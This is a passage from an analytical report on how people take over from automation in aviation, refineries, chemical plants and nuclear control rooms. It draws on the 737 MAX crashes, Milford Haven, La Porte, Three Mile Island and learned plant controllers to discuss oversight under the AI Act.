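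### Two Lion Air flights in the same aircraft

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had flown with the same sensor fault the day before. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. According to the FAA's summary of Indonesia's final report, a repairer had miscalibrated the left sensor before mechanics installed it.

On the earlier flight, the captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off and continued until landing. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the trim motor's switches to cut-out, then returned them to normal, and the problem came back almost at once. The captain cut the motor out again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Switching the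 motor off, on and off again was good diagnosis because it showed that the motor was causing the trouble.

Indonesia's final report records that a third pilot, travelling as a passenger, sat in the cockpit and helped the crew. A third person with no controls to hold can watch the trim wheel and think about what its movement means. Neither Boeing's assumptions nor the FAA's guidance included a third pilot. The flight shows that pilots could solve the problem, but not that an ordinary crew of two would, and certainly not within four seconds.

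After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. According to the Indonesian report, the entry in the aircraft's log left out the stick shaker and the use of the cut-out switches. The next crew therefore took over an aircraft with the same fault without knowing that using the switches had saved the previous flight.

On Lion Air 610, the warnings again began at take-off. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and they trimmed against it. MCAS activated again about five seconds after they stopped trimming. They then put the flaps back out for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, though they had no way of knowing that. In the six minutes after they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down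 more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time until the last few, when they did not trim back far enough. Indonesian investigators found that the captain had handed control to the first officer shortly before the crash without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed.

This crew kept control for minutes against repeated activations, so a test that stopped the clock at their first trim input would have recorded a success. But they never identified the fault and disconnected the motor, so the failure lies mostly under P_c, not P_t. Boeing had examined repeated activations during development and decided that they were no worse than a single one. That would be true if a pilot fully corrected the trim after each activation and was never tired, distracted or replaced.

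MCAS's stop-start pattern also made the problem harder to diagnose. Boeing reasoned that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway. But MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and started again five seconds later, so each correction seemed to have worked.

### Ethiopian 302: what the cut-out switches left behind

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the signs of a failed sensor. It told crews to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the switches at cut-out for the rest of the flight. The software stayed the same for the time being. In the AI Act's terms, the directive was an oversight measure for the deployer to carry out. Ethiopian 302 was the first fatal crash in which that measure was tested.

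Shortly after lift-off, the captain's angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the reading on the other side. The stick shaker and several alerts went off. When the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain trimmed the nose part of the way back up. This was about 12 seconds after the movement began, three times the assumed reaction time. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the captain reversed all of the new movement, but not what remained of the first. The pilots discussed the cut-out switches and then used them.

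That was the correct stop function, and it did stop MCAS. It also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, because both worked through the same motor. The stabiliser stayed in a nose-down position, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. They could now move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried it and told the captain it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft had gone past its maximum operating speed. The faster an aircraft flies with its stabiliser out of position, the greater the air loads on the tail and the harder the wheel is to turn.

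The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches about 32 seconds before impact. The crew had evidently reconnected the motor, presumably because they found no other way to move the stabiliser. The inputs were too short to help much. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after take-off.

The crew did what clause (e) of the AI Act's Article 14 envisages: they interrupted the automation with a control made for that purpose. Once stopped, MCAS could do no more harm, but the aircraft was already in an unsafe state, and each second at high power made it harder to correct. A crew that used the electric trim to remove the column forces before moving the switches would have had an aircraft they could fly by hand. A note in the FAA's directive mentioned this only as an option, and following it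 meant spending more time with the faulty system still connected, when the natural thing to do was to stop it at once.

A designer could have avoided the dilemma with a switch that disconnected only the automatic commands and let the pilots keep using the trim motor. On the MAX, the stop function cut off both the automatic commands and the motor, which was the best tool for undoing their effects.

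### How far the crew's actions mattered

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the accident to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. It traced the false sensor reading to an electrical fault and pointed to defects from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB and the French BEA, which had taken part in the investigation, agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected to much of the rest. The NTSB said the evidence indicated that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane.

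The larger dispute was over the pilots' performance, which the NTSB thought the Ethiopian report did not deal with adequately. The BEA held that the crew had not carried out the procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed before MCAS first activated, had made too little use of the electric trim, and had not reduced thrust when the speed became excessive. Lower speed would have made both the column and the hand wheel easier to move.

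The French and American points about the crew are valid within limits, because reducing thrust probably would have helped. But all three countries had an interest in the matter. Boeing is an American company, the engines came from a joint venture between an American and a French firm, and Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state. The NTSB's 2019 report does not settle the dispute. When the NTSB published its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that they dealt with the gap between the certification assumptions and what crews faced, and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

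The disagreement matters less for a safety assessment than it first appears. Birds will sometimes hit a sensor on the outside of the nose, so the design had to tolerate the sensor's failure whatever the cause. If survival required the crew to deal with a false stall warning, control the speed, trim fully and only then cut out the motor, the original assessment should have listed those steps and tested whether ordinary crews complete them. The BEA's criticisms in effect describe the competence that the approval assumed, though they also give airlines a good reason to train crews for it.

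### What regulators changed

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and kept it grounded for 20 months. The changes it then required reduced what the design asks of the pilots:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act on a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can move the stabiliser only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
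- A limit on its movement leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone.
- The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft.

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system no longer depend on how promptly the crew performs a procedure. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the rest of the system against this requirement, they found that an extremely unlikely fault in a flight control computer had also required timely action from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects the commands such a fault produces and shuts them down automatically, as Bainbridge would have advised.

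Safety still depends partly on the pilots. Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special MAX training before flying the aircraft again. The simulator evaluations used airline pilots with different levels of experience as well as Boeing's own pilots. The FAA also required tests of the force needed to turn the hand wheel, and accepted that this force met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. Ethiopian 302 was flying faster than that, so the tests do not show that a crew could turn the wheel in the same situation, which the new MCAS is meant to prevent.

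Other regulators did not rely only on the FAA. The *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes how one of them expanded its own review from MCAS to the entire flight control system and treated the interface between pilot and aircraft as critically important.

Changing the general rules was harder than changing one aircraft. The NTSB had asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and calls for assessments of significant design changes to consider realistic pilot response times. This is better than assuming four seconds without explanation, but the Act leaves others to determine what response time is realistic.

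The Act also barred the FAA, after a two-year grace period, from certifying new airliner models without an alerting system that helps crews decide what to deal with first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had found that the MAX's alerting system did not have to meet all the latest requirements, because the aircraft legally counted as a variant of a design from 1967. Boeing had two more MAX versions awaiting approval when the grace period ended. Although the MAX had prompted the rule, Congress exempted both versions in December 2022, on condition that the MAX fleet received further safety improvements. One argument for the exemption was that two different alerting systems could confuse pilots who switch between versions.

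In 2024 the FAA revised its main regulation on system safety assessments, broadly as a working group had recommended in 2001 and the international panel had urged it to do quickly. The revision mainly concerns combinations of failures, including hidden ones, and sets no new reaction time for pilots. The panel had more specifically recommended that the FAA base recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that account for surprise and the conditions in which faults occur. That would require many experiments, because the time depends on the fault, the other alarms and the action needed. A manufacturer could avoid much of this work by designing systems that don't need a fast response, as Boeing eventually did.

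### Testing a takeover before allowing it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recently had to examine an assumption about takeovers before any airline relied on it. Aircraft makers had proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other slept, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on board. EASA calls these flights "extended minimum-crew operations" and required them to be at least as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

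EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined its literature reviews, interviews, large survey and two simulator experiments. For each event that might occur during cruise, from turbulence to an engine failure or a sick passenger, they asked how the second pilot helps to handle it and what could replace that help.

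Under the plan, the pilot on duty may have to take over from the autopilot alone, and the sleeping pilot may have to wake and take over from a colleague. People perform worse just after waking, an effect called *sleep inertia*, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. The procedure used in the experiments barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. In an emergency that short, the woken pilot could help in time only by breaking the 15-minute rule.

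Most pilots in one of the experiments found it hard to follow the rule of waiting 15 minutes after waking. Several called a fixed waiting period unrealistic, especially when the captain was the one waking up. A safety case that relied on the full wait would therefore have assumed behaviour that the trial had already shown to be unlikely. Dropping the rule would not solve the problem, because people are poor judges of how alert they are after waking.

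Some of the simulator results were favourable. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, and the researchers saw no effect of sleep inertia on performance. But few pilots took part. The woken pilot was also back in the cockpit before the fire began, so this part of the trial did not test the worst case, in which the fire wakes the pilot.

Cross-checking was another difficulty. In one trial, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a medical diversion, and the mistake was discovered only after the other pilot returned. That is a single case, but nearly all the participants in that experiment worried about having nobody check their decisions. Rutten and colleagues think that aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking the rest.

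The lone pilot might also fall ill. In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart-rate sensors were not yet accurate enough to match a fellow pilot, particularly when the incapacitation was only partial. Software that looks for odd control inputs is of little use in cruise, because a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. The study also considered toilet breaks, when a pilot may have to hand over at short notice to someone who has just woken up.

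The manufacturers can fairly reply that European rules already let one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. The new plan would lengthen the absence to as much as two and a half hours, which would give more time for something to go wrong and leave the returning pilot less aware of the state of the flight. The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the new cockpit systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work.

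The study concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate equivalent safety. Under EASA's condition, that was enough to hold the plan back, even without proof that the plan was dangerous. By contrast, the FAA's guidance had let manufacturers, including Boeing, use the four-second figure without evidence that airline pilots could meet it.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA decided it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going further. The agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). By then, manufacturers would need equipment that detects a failing pilot about as quickly as a copilot does.

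## The Milford Haven refinery explosion and taking over a process plant

Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had about five hours to take over on 24 July 1994, compared with the minutes pilots often have, but they did not prevent an explosion. A refinery's control system reads the instruments and moves the valves while a few operators watch screens. When something upsets the process, the operators take over parts of it by hand and leave the rest on automatic, so a takeover can last most of a shift.

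### From the storm to the explosion

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its full investigation in 1997 as *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. According to the report, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units on the Sunday morning. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, which fed the others, and staff shut that unit down. Over the morning they also shut down every unit in the cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

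In that unit, a faulty control valve had closed the outlet of a process vessel, but the control system showed the valve as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbon into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which leads to the flare, the tall burner that disposes of a refinery's unwanted gas. A tank called a knock-out drum catches liquid on the way, but far too much arrived. Liquid broke through into the drum's outlet pipe, which failed, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped. The vapour reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded at 1:23 pm. Nobody died, and 26 people had minor injuries.

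In principle, the operators could have caught the false valve reading, because if liquid keeps entering a vessel and none arrives at the next one, the valve between them can't be open. They needed to see both flows together to notice this, but the HSE found that the control panel graphics did not give the necessary overview of the process. An operator who has to look up the two flows on separate screens will probably compare them only after starting to suspect the valve.

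The HSE also found that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Their reluctance is understandable, because a catalytic cracker is slow and expensive to restart, and during a long upset each new fault can look like one more thing to fix. A procedure could require a shutdown under conditions set in advance, such as when operators can't account for the liquid in a vessel within a set time. But the record of go-arounds in aviation suggests that people may carry on past a limit they know well.

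The refinery had also not maintained its equipment and instruments adequately, and had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. One change had slowed the removal of liquid from the knock-out drum. Better operators would have had a better chance, but they would still have relied on a flare system that could not cope with the liquid.

The explosion then disabled that system, which left no safe way to dispose of the remaining hydrocarbons. The safest course was to cool the nearby vessels and let the fires burn out, which took until Tuesday evening.

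### Counting the alarms

The HSE's list of failures includes an excessive number of alarms, which made the operators' response less effective. Two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. If each operator needed 5 seconds to read and acknowledge an alarm, the two together could clear only 24 a minute, so they would have fallen behind even if they had done nothing else.

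The industry has since agreed on limits for alarms. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, published by an association of companies that use industrial equipment and now in its fourth edition (2024). According to ABB, which makes control systems, the guide first appeared in 1999 and a related standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both to define an **alarm flood** as a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage, for instance more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

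ABB cites EEMUA benchmarks of fewer than one alarm in ten minutes during steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Alarms at Milford Haven came at a rate equivalent to 250 in ten minutes, 25 times the benchmark for an upset. Chemical Engineering reports that both publications also treat a long-term average of 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage. At that rate, the 275 alarms would have taken almost 23 hours to arrive.

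These limits are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write them, as Chemical Engineering also notes. They aren't experimental thresholds, and an operator who copes with 12 alarms an hour won't suddenly fail at 13. But one alarm every 2.4 seconds would exceed any plausible limit.

A long-term average can also hide a flood of alarms. Suppose a plant averages 0.9 alarms every ten minutes for 30 days, a total of 3,888. A burst of 275 more would raise the average only to 0.96, which still meets the benchmark for steady operation. An inspector therefore has to look at the worst ten minutes as well as the monthly average.

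Sorting alarms by urgency helps, but not enough. EEMUA's benchmark is that about 5 percent of alarms should have high priority. At Milford Haven, that would have meant about 14 urgent alarms in 11 minutes, which is still a flood. Engineers also have to remove alarms that need no action and suppress those that follow from a known event, such as the low-flow alarms after a pump stops. Suppression is risky, though, because a low-flow alarm might have a different cause.

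### La Porte: a true alarm and a familiar explanation

Four workers died at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, on 15 November 2014, after staff failed to diagnose a fault. Most of the work that led to the accident was manual, and a lower alarm rate would probably not have saved the workers.

The unit had shut down five days earlier after water diluted one of its raw materials. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), water then got into a feed pipe for methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical, and the two formed an ice-like plug in the cold. Workers ran hot water over the pipe to melt the plug. The chemical would expand as it warmed, so they also opened valves to a pipe that carried waste gas to an incinerator. They did not realise that liquid methyl mercaptan could now flow into the waste-gas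 pipe. The plug cleared early on Saturday.

High-pressure alarms began at 2:51 a.m. The operators thought condensate had collected in the waste-gas pipe, as it often did. They believed it was mostly water, and draining it by hand had brought the pressure down many times. The shift supervisor and an operator went separately to the building, probably to drain the pipe again. Between 3:01 and 3:13 someone, most likely the supervisor, opened the drain valves on the third floor. Methyl mercaptan poured out, vaporised and killed the supervisor.

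Three gas detectors set off alarms in the control room between 3:24 and 3:26, but the operator at the control board was still trying to reduce the pressure and did not recognise a major release. About four minutes later, the other operator radioed for help from inside the building. Colleagues ran in without breathing protection, and one of them died. That worker's brother followed with three escape respirators, helped another colleague get out, and died trying to save his brother. The operator who had called for help also died.

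The high-pressure alarms at La Porte were accurate, unlike the valve reading at Milford Haven. The first came at least 10 minutes, and perhaps 22, before anyone opened the drain. That was probably enough time to ask what else could be in the pipe, especially since workers had connected it to the methyl mercaptan line themselves. In the nuclear method, this failure counts under P_c, the chance of getting it wrong despite having enough time. Experience made the wrong answer more attractive because that answer had often been right before.

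Some staff also attributed the gas alarms to the work on the plug and did not treat them as an emergency. Methyl mercaptan set off 32 alarms in the 17 hours before the accident, an average of one every 32 minutes. Those alarms alone would easily meet EEMUA's benchmark for steady operation. Staff could not judge the danger by smell either. People can smell methyl mercaptan at 2 parts per billion, but the alarms sounded at 25 parts per million, which is 12,500 times higher. With enough exposure, people can also stop smelling it altogether.

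The detectors inside the building measured only up to 25 parts per million, the level at which they raised the alarm. Methyl mercaptan becomes immediately dangerous to life at 150. The control room would therefore have shown the same reading for a leak just large enough to trigger the alarm as for a lethal one. The building had no automatic lights or sirens to warn people at the door, so they depended on the board operator to recognise the danger and tell them.

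DuPont's instructions did not require breathing apparatus for the draining job, though it would have protected the supervisor even if the diagnosis was wrong. When people may misread a situation, their first action should be safe under every likely explanation. The pilots' drill of setting pitch and power before analysing the fault follows the same principle.

The emergency plan also relied on the shift supervisor to tell responders about the chemicals in the unit, but the supervisor had died before anyone called them. The board operator asked for "rescue people", so the team first came with ropes and harnesses, equipped for a fall or confined-space rescue. The truck that carried their breathing apparatus would not start. When the first team entered the building at about 4:25, the drain valves had been open for more than 70 minutes.

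### The operator as a layer of protection

Process engineers estimate how often an operator will fail to respond to an alarm. They use this estimate in *layer of protection analysis*, which lists the safeguards against an accident and multiplies their probabilities of failure. They usually use the method alongside IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants.

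Suppose a vessel would overfill once in ten years if nobody intervened. An operator answers the high-level alarm correctly nine times in ten, and an automatic shutdown works 99 times in 100. The expected number of accidents is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in 10,000 years.

A company may normally claim a failure rate no lower than one in ten for an alarm and the person who answers it. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a short guide for practitioners, anyone who claims a lower rate must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system. That system then needs a *safety integrity level*, a formal reliability grade with requirements for design and testing. Few control rooms could justify such a grade for a person.

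The one-in-ten failure rate assumes that the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do, and there is time to do it. A common rule of thumb is at least 10 minutes, though many companies want more. Digital Refining warns that some plants assume unrealistic figures, especially where the alarm rate exceeds what operators can manage. If operators facing a flood of alarms fail nine times in ten instead of once, the accident in the example would be expected about once every 1,100 years, rather than once every 10,000 years as the calculation on file shows.

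The waterworks would pass the ten-minute rule, because its operators have 12 minutes. But with the spread of response times and errors assumed earlier, about 40 percent of operators would fail, four times the usual allowance. A minimum time is useful for excluding hopeless cases, but it can't replace measuring how long real operators take.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The California Department of Industrial Relations' rule for oil refineries, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, therefore requires the layers to be independent of each other and of whatever started the trouble. If half of the automatic shutdown's failures come from a stuck level sensor, and the operator's alarm uses the same sensor, both layers fail together when it sticks. An accident would then be expected about once every 1,800 years, even though no component has become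 less reliable.

Engineers keep the automatic shutdown separate from normal control, with its own sensors, logic and valves. At Milford Haven the control system showed a closed valve as open, and a shutdown system that relied on the same signal would also have treated the valve as open. A separate level sensor on the vessel could have stopped the feed regardless of the valve reading.

Separation also protects against attack, provided the attacker can't also reach the safety system. Perez describes Triton, malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 that was built to reprogram the safety controllers. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

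Automatic protection still depends on people to keep it working between emergencies. At La Porte, an interlock (a device that automatically blocks an unsafe condition) should have prevented the dilution that stopped the unit. Workers had bypassed it for maintenance in the spring, and nobody checked that it was back in service before the plant restarted. People had months to correct this mistake, while an alarm would have needed a response within minutes.

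Some engineers would reasonably object to automating every response, because a shutdown system can trip on a false reading, and shutting down and restarting a plant are both riskier than running it steadily. Designers reduce this problem by using three sensors and tripping the system only when at least two agree. Operators are still valuable for slow or unusual faults, which no automatic trip covers. California ranks removing or reducing the hazard as the best safeguard, followed by passive barriers, then automatic or other active equipment, with procedures and training last.

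### Bringing a plant down in order

A controlled stop under the machinery rules takes seconds, but a process plant may need hours to shut down. Its vessels hold hot material, often under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. If a reaction gives off heat and someone cuts the power to the whole unit, the cooling pumps may stop while the reaction continues. The temperature then rises, the reaction speeds up and the pressure climbs. Operators normally stop the feed first, keep the cooling running, and then release the pressure and remove the remaining material. Perez calls this a "sequenced shutdown".

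A plant that has stopped isn't necessarily safe either. The plug at La Porte formed while the unit was down, and workers created the fatal connection while trying to restart it. California's rule addresses this by defining a "process" to include units under partial or unplanned shutdown, so its duties continue after the stop. The employer must carry out a safety review before bringing hazardous material back into the unit and have a separate procedure for starting up after an emergency shutdown.

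US federal law covers shutdown in 29 CFR 1910.119(f), part of the workplace safety standard for highly hazardous chemicals. Employers must write down in advance when an emergency shutdown is required, a decision that Article 14 of the AI Act leaves open. They must also assign the shutdown to "qualified operators", who can carry it out "in a safe and timely manner". The provision sets no time limit, which is sensible for a rule that covers thousands of different processes.

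Perez notes that a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant directly, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a court for an order. The order can't bar the workers needed to shut the plant down safely, because sending everyone home at once could cause the accident the order was meant to prevent.

The European Union's Seveso III directive relies on plans and inspections. Operators of the most hazardous sites must submit a safety report showing what protection and intervention measures they have. The directive's requirements for safety management mention alarm management and temporary stoppages, two of the problems at Milford Haven and La Porte. Under Article 19, member states must prohibit the use of a site if its safety measures are seriously deficient. This power can keep a badly protected plant from running, but authorities could not use it to intervene in the last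 11 minutes.

California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Its rule, in force since October 2017, separates three powers:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge shut down a unit, partly or completely, because of a process safety hazard.
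- The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

Unlike an escalator, a refinery can't have a stop button that anyone may press. A maintenance worker may be the first to see a leak but not know what a sudden stop would do to the next unit. California's arrangement combines the worker's observation with the operator's knowledge, but it requires them to talk, which takes extra time and can fail. At La Porte, people who heard the radio call for help interpreted it differently, and nobody who answered it knew about the gas.

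Operators also need to be able to use their authority to stop when managers press them to keep producing. The rule requires employers to document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown made under an operator's authority. These records could show how often people recommend a shutdown and how often the operator agrees, but they would leave out cases in which nobody spoke up. According to Perez, federal law alone gives employees a right to refuse dangerous work but no express power to recommend that the unit stop. The California Legislature has considered a bill, SB 966, that would require employers to adopt the same three-part procedure by April 2027.

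California also sets stricter competence requirements than the AI Act. A "qualified operator" must have demonstrated the ability to perform all assigned duties safely. Employers must test operators and retrain them at least every three years. Three years is a long gap between training sessions for an emergency that never arises in ordinary work. The rule also does not require the test to include a surprise or an alarm flood.

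The rule requires a written analysis of human factors, including staffing, fatigue, the complexity of tasks and how long they take. It doesn't expressly require the employer to state how much time an operator would have to act, but a safeguard analysis that relies on an operator would be hard to defend without both times. The safeguard analysis must also use failure rates from the site or, if there are none, from the industry. A company therefore can't simply assume that an operator will perform well, as Boeing in effect assumed that a pilot would respond in four seconds.

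### Learned controllers

Conventional plant controllers follow rules written by engineers. With *reinforcement learning*, software develops its own rules by trying actions, usually in a simulator first, and keeping those that score best. In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR used such a controller to run part of a distillation process at a JSR plant for 35 days. Existing automatic methods had not worked for this task, so experienced operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. The plant's next owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. Yokogawa reported that the controller cut steam consumption by about 40 percent compared with manual control.

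This is a clear industrial success, but it may lead to the deskilling that Bainbridge described. The operators who could take over in 2022 had learned the job by doing it every day, and the steam savings give the company a good reason not to switch the controller off just so that operators can practise.

Yokogawa's published results cover running time, product quality and energy. They don't include how often operators had to resume manual control, how long that took them, or how well the process ran afterwards. The 35-day run shows that the controller can operate the process, but it isn't evidence of how successfully operators could take over.

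What the operator has to take over depends on what the learned controller controls. If it only sets targets for ordinary control loops, those loops can keep the process steady when someone disconnects the learned controller. If it moves the valves directly, another controller or a person has to take over every valve at once. Even in the first design, the loops may keep following the last targets a faulty controller chose, much as the 737 MAX stayed out of trim after its pilots had cut off MCAS. A safer design would return to targets that engineers had already tested, at a rate the process could tolerate.

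A more efficient controller may also leave the operator less time to respond. Suppose a column can warm by 10 degrees before it reaches a dangerous limit, and a fault heats it by half a degree a minute. The operator then has 20 minutes. If the controller saves energy by running 6 degrees closer to the limit, only 8 minutes remain. The company would have to redo its analysis of the operator as a protective layer, because 8 minutes is below even the common ten-minute rule. A separate automatic shutdown would work in both cases, so a well-protected plant is a better place than most to try a learned controller.

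So far, control-room experiments have mainly studied AI that advises an operator who is still in control. The European CISC (Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems) project, for example, used a simulated formaldehyde plant to study operators with various kinds of support, including software that recommended actions. Such experiments can show whether advice helps someone find a fault among many alarms, but they don't measure what happens when a controller hands back a plant it has run for months, because volunteers who learned the simulator that day have no long-held skills to lose.

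Companies that run plants with learned controllers could collect the missing data themselves. An operator could run the process by hand for a few hours each month, with the automatic shutdown active, while the company recorded how far the process strayed from its targets. Simulator sessions could test operators, without warning, on failures that are too dangerous to stage in a working plant. The monthly runs would lose some steam, but they would keep the operators in practice.

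## Nuclear control rooms: operator time limits and the Chernobyl shutdown button

Early on 28 March 1979, a fault cut off the main water supply to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Within seconds the protection system dropped the control rods into the core and ended the chain reaction, as designed. About half of the core still melted over the next few hours, because the fuel kept giving off heat (at first about 6 percent of full power) and too little water was left to carry it away.

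### Two hours with an open valve

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the panel led the operators to believe that the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of what it held.

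The operators also had to deal with a maintenance error. Emergency pumps had started up to feed the steam generators, but closed valves blocked both lines. Physics Today quotes the official inquiry as saying that fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the pumps were running but missed two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. It took eight minutes for anyone to notice and open the valves.

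Other pumps had started automatically, as they should have, to replace the water escaping from the reactor, but the operators cut back their flow. They had learned never to let the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, fill up completely, and its water level was rising. With a valve open at the top of the tank, the level can rise while the core is losing water. If the operators had left those pumps alone, the accident would have been minor. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the early stages, which would count as an alarm flood under the limits refineries later adopted. The operators ended the leak after 2 hours and 22 minutes by closing a backup valve.

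The operators had plenty of time, and the stop had succeeded, but they misunderstood the state of the plant. They had the kind of override power that Article 14 of the AI Act requires for overseers, and they used it against a safety system that was working correctly.

A relief valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. According to the President's Commission on Three Mile Island, the operators there also interfered with the emergency water supply, apparently because they relied on the rising water level. Nothing serious followed because they closed off the valve after about 20 minutes and the plant was running at only 9 percent power. The commission found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events.

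### Half an hour without operators

Reactor designers deal with slow diagnosis mainly by not relying on operators early in an accident. In a common convention, applied strictly in Germany for example, the safety analysis gives operators no *credit* for roughly the first thirty minutes, meaning it assumes they do nothing useful in that time. Automatic systems and the physical design must keep the plant safe on their own during that period, and the designer has to change the plant if they can't.

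The convention limits what a designer may count on but doesn't restrict what operators may do. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency water within the first five minutes. To prevent that, a designer would also have to make it hard to cancel an automatic safety action early, which would take away some of the control that oversight laws are meant to give people.

American practice is less uniform. The American Nuclear Society has a standard for the time that operators need, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its early version, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), sets out "time tests" for each safety action. Designers may leave an action to an operator if it passes. Otherwise, they must automate it or redesign the system.

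A later edition explains that the intervals are the minimum time a plant's design must allow before relying on an operator to act. The ANS expected operators to act faster in practice and did not intend the intervals as estimates of their response times. Makers of airliners, by contrast, had treated their four-second figure as a maximum. People can die if a response takes longer than the assumed maximum, whereas setting a minimum too high adds expense.

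The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time limits for manual actions. Tracking matters because changes to a plant over the decades, such as a new pump or a higher power output, can shorten the time available even if the operators' procedures stay the same. The NRC also reviews changes that give people new tasks and could affect safety as a result, such as a proposal to replace an automatic action with a manual one.

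### People in place of fire barriers

The NRC's 2007 guide to manual actions during fires, which drew the distinction between feasible and reliable actions, came out of a dispute over such a replacement. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The NRC then required plants to separate such systems. Plants could use a three-hour fire barrier, or they could install fire detectors and automatic extinguishing along with either a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of clear space.

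In the early 1990s, a widely used fire barrier material, Thermo-Lag, turned out not to last as long in a fire as required. Inspectors later found that some plants had neither upgraded nor replaced it. Instead, these plants planned to send operators out during a fire to work valves and breakers by hand, and had not asked for approval to do so. When the NRC told the industry in 2002 that this broke the rules, an industry representative replied that the practice was widespread. An extra procedure costs a plant less than a new wall, and nobody can see the difference in protection until there is a fire.

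The NRC began to write criteria for such actions into a regulation, but stopped because the regulation would not have reduced exemption requests much. It instead published the criteria as guidance for the staff who review those requests. The criteria are not binding as a regulation would be, but a plant that wants an exemption has good reason to meet them.

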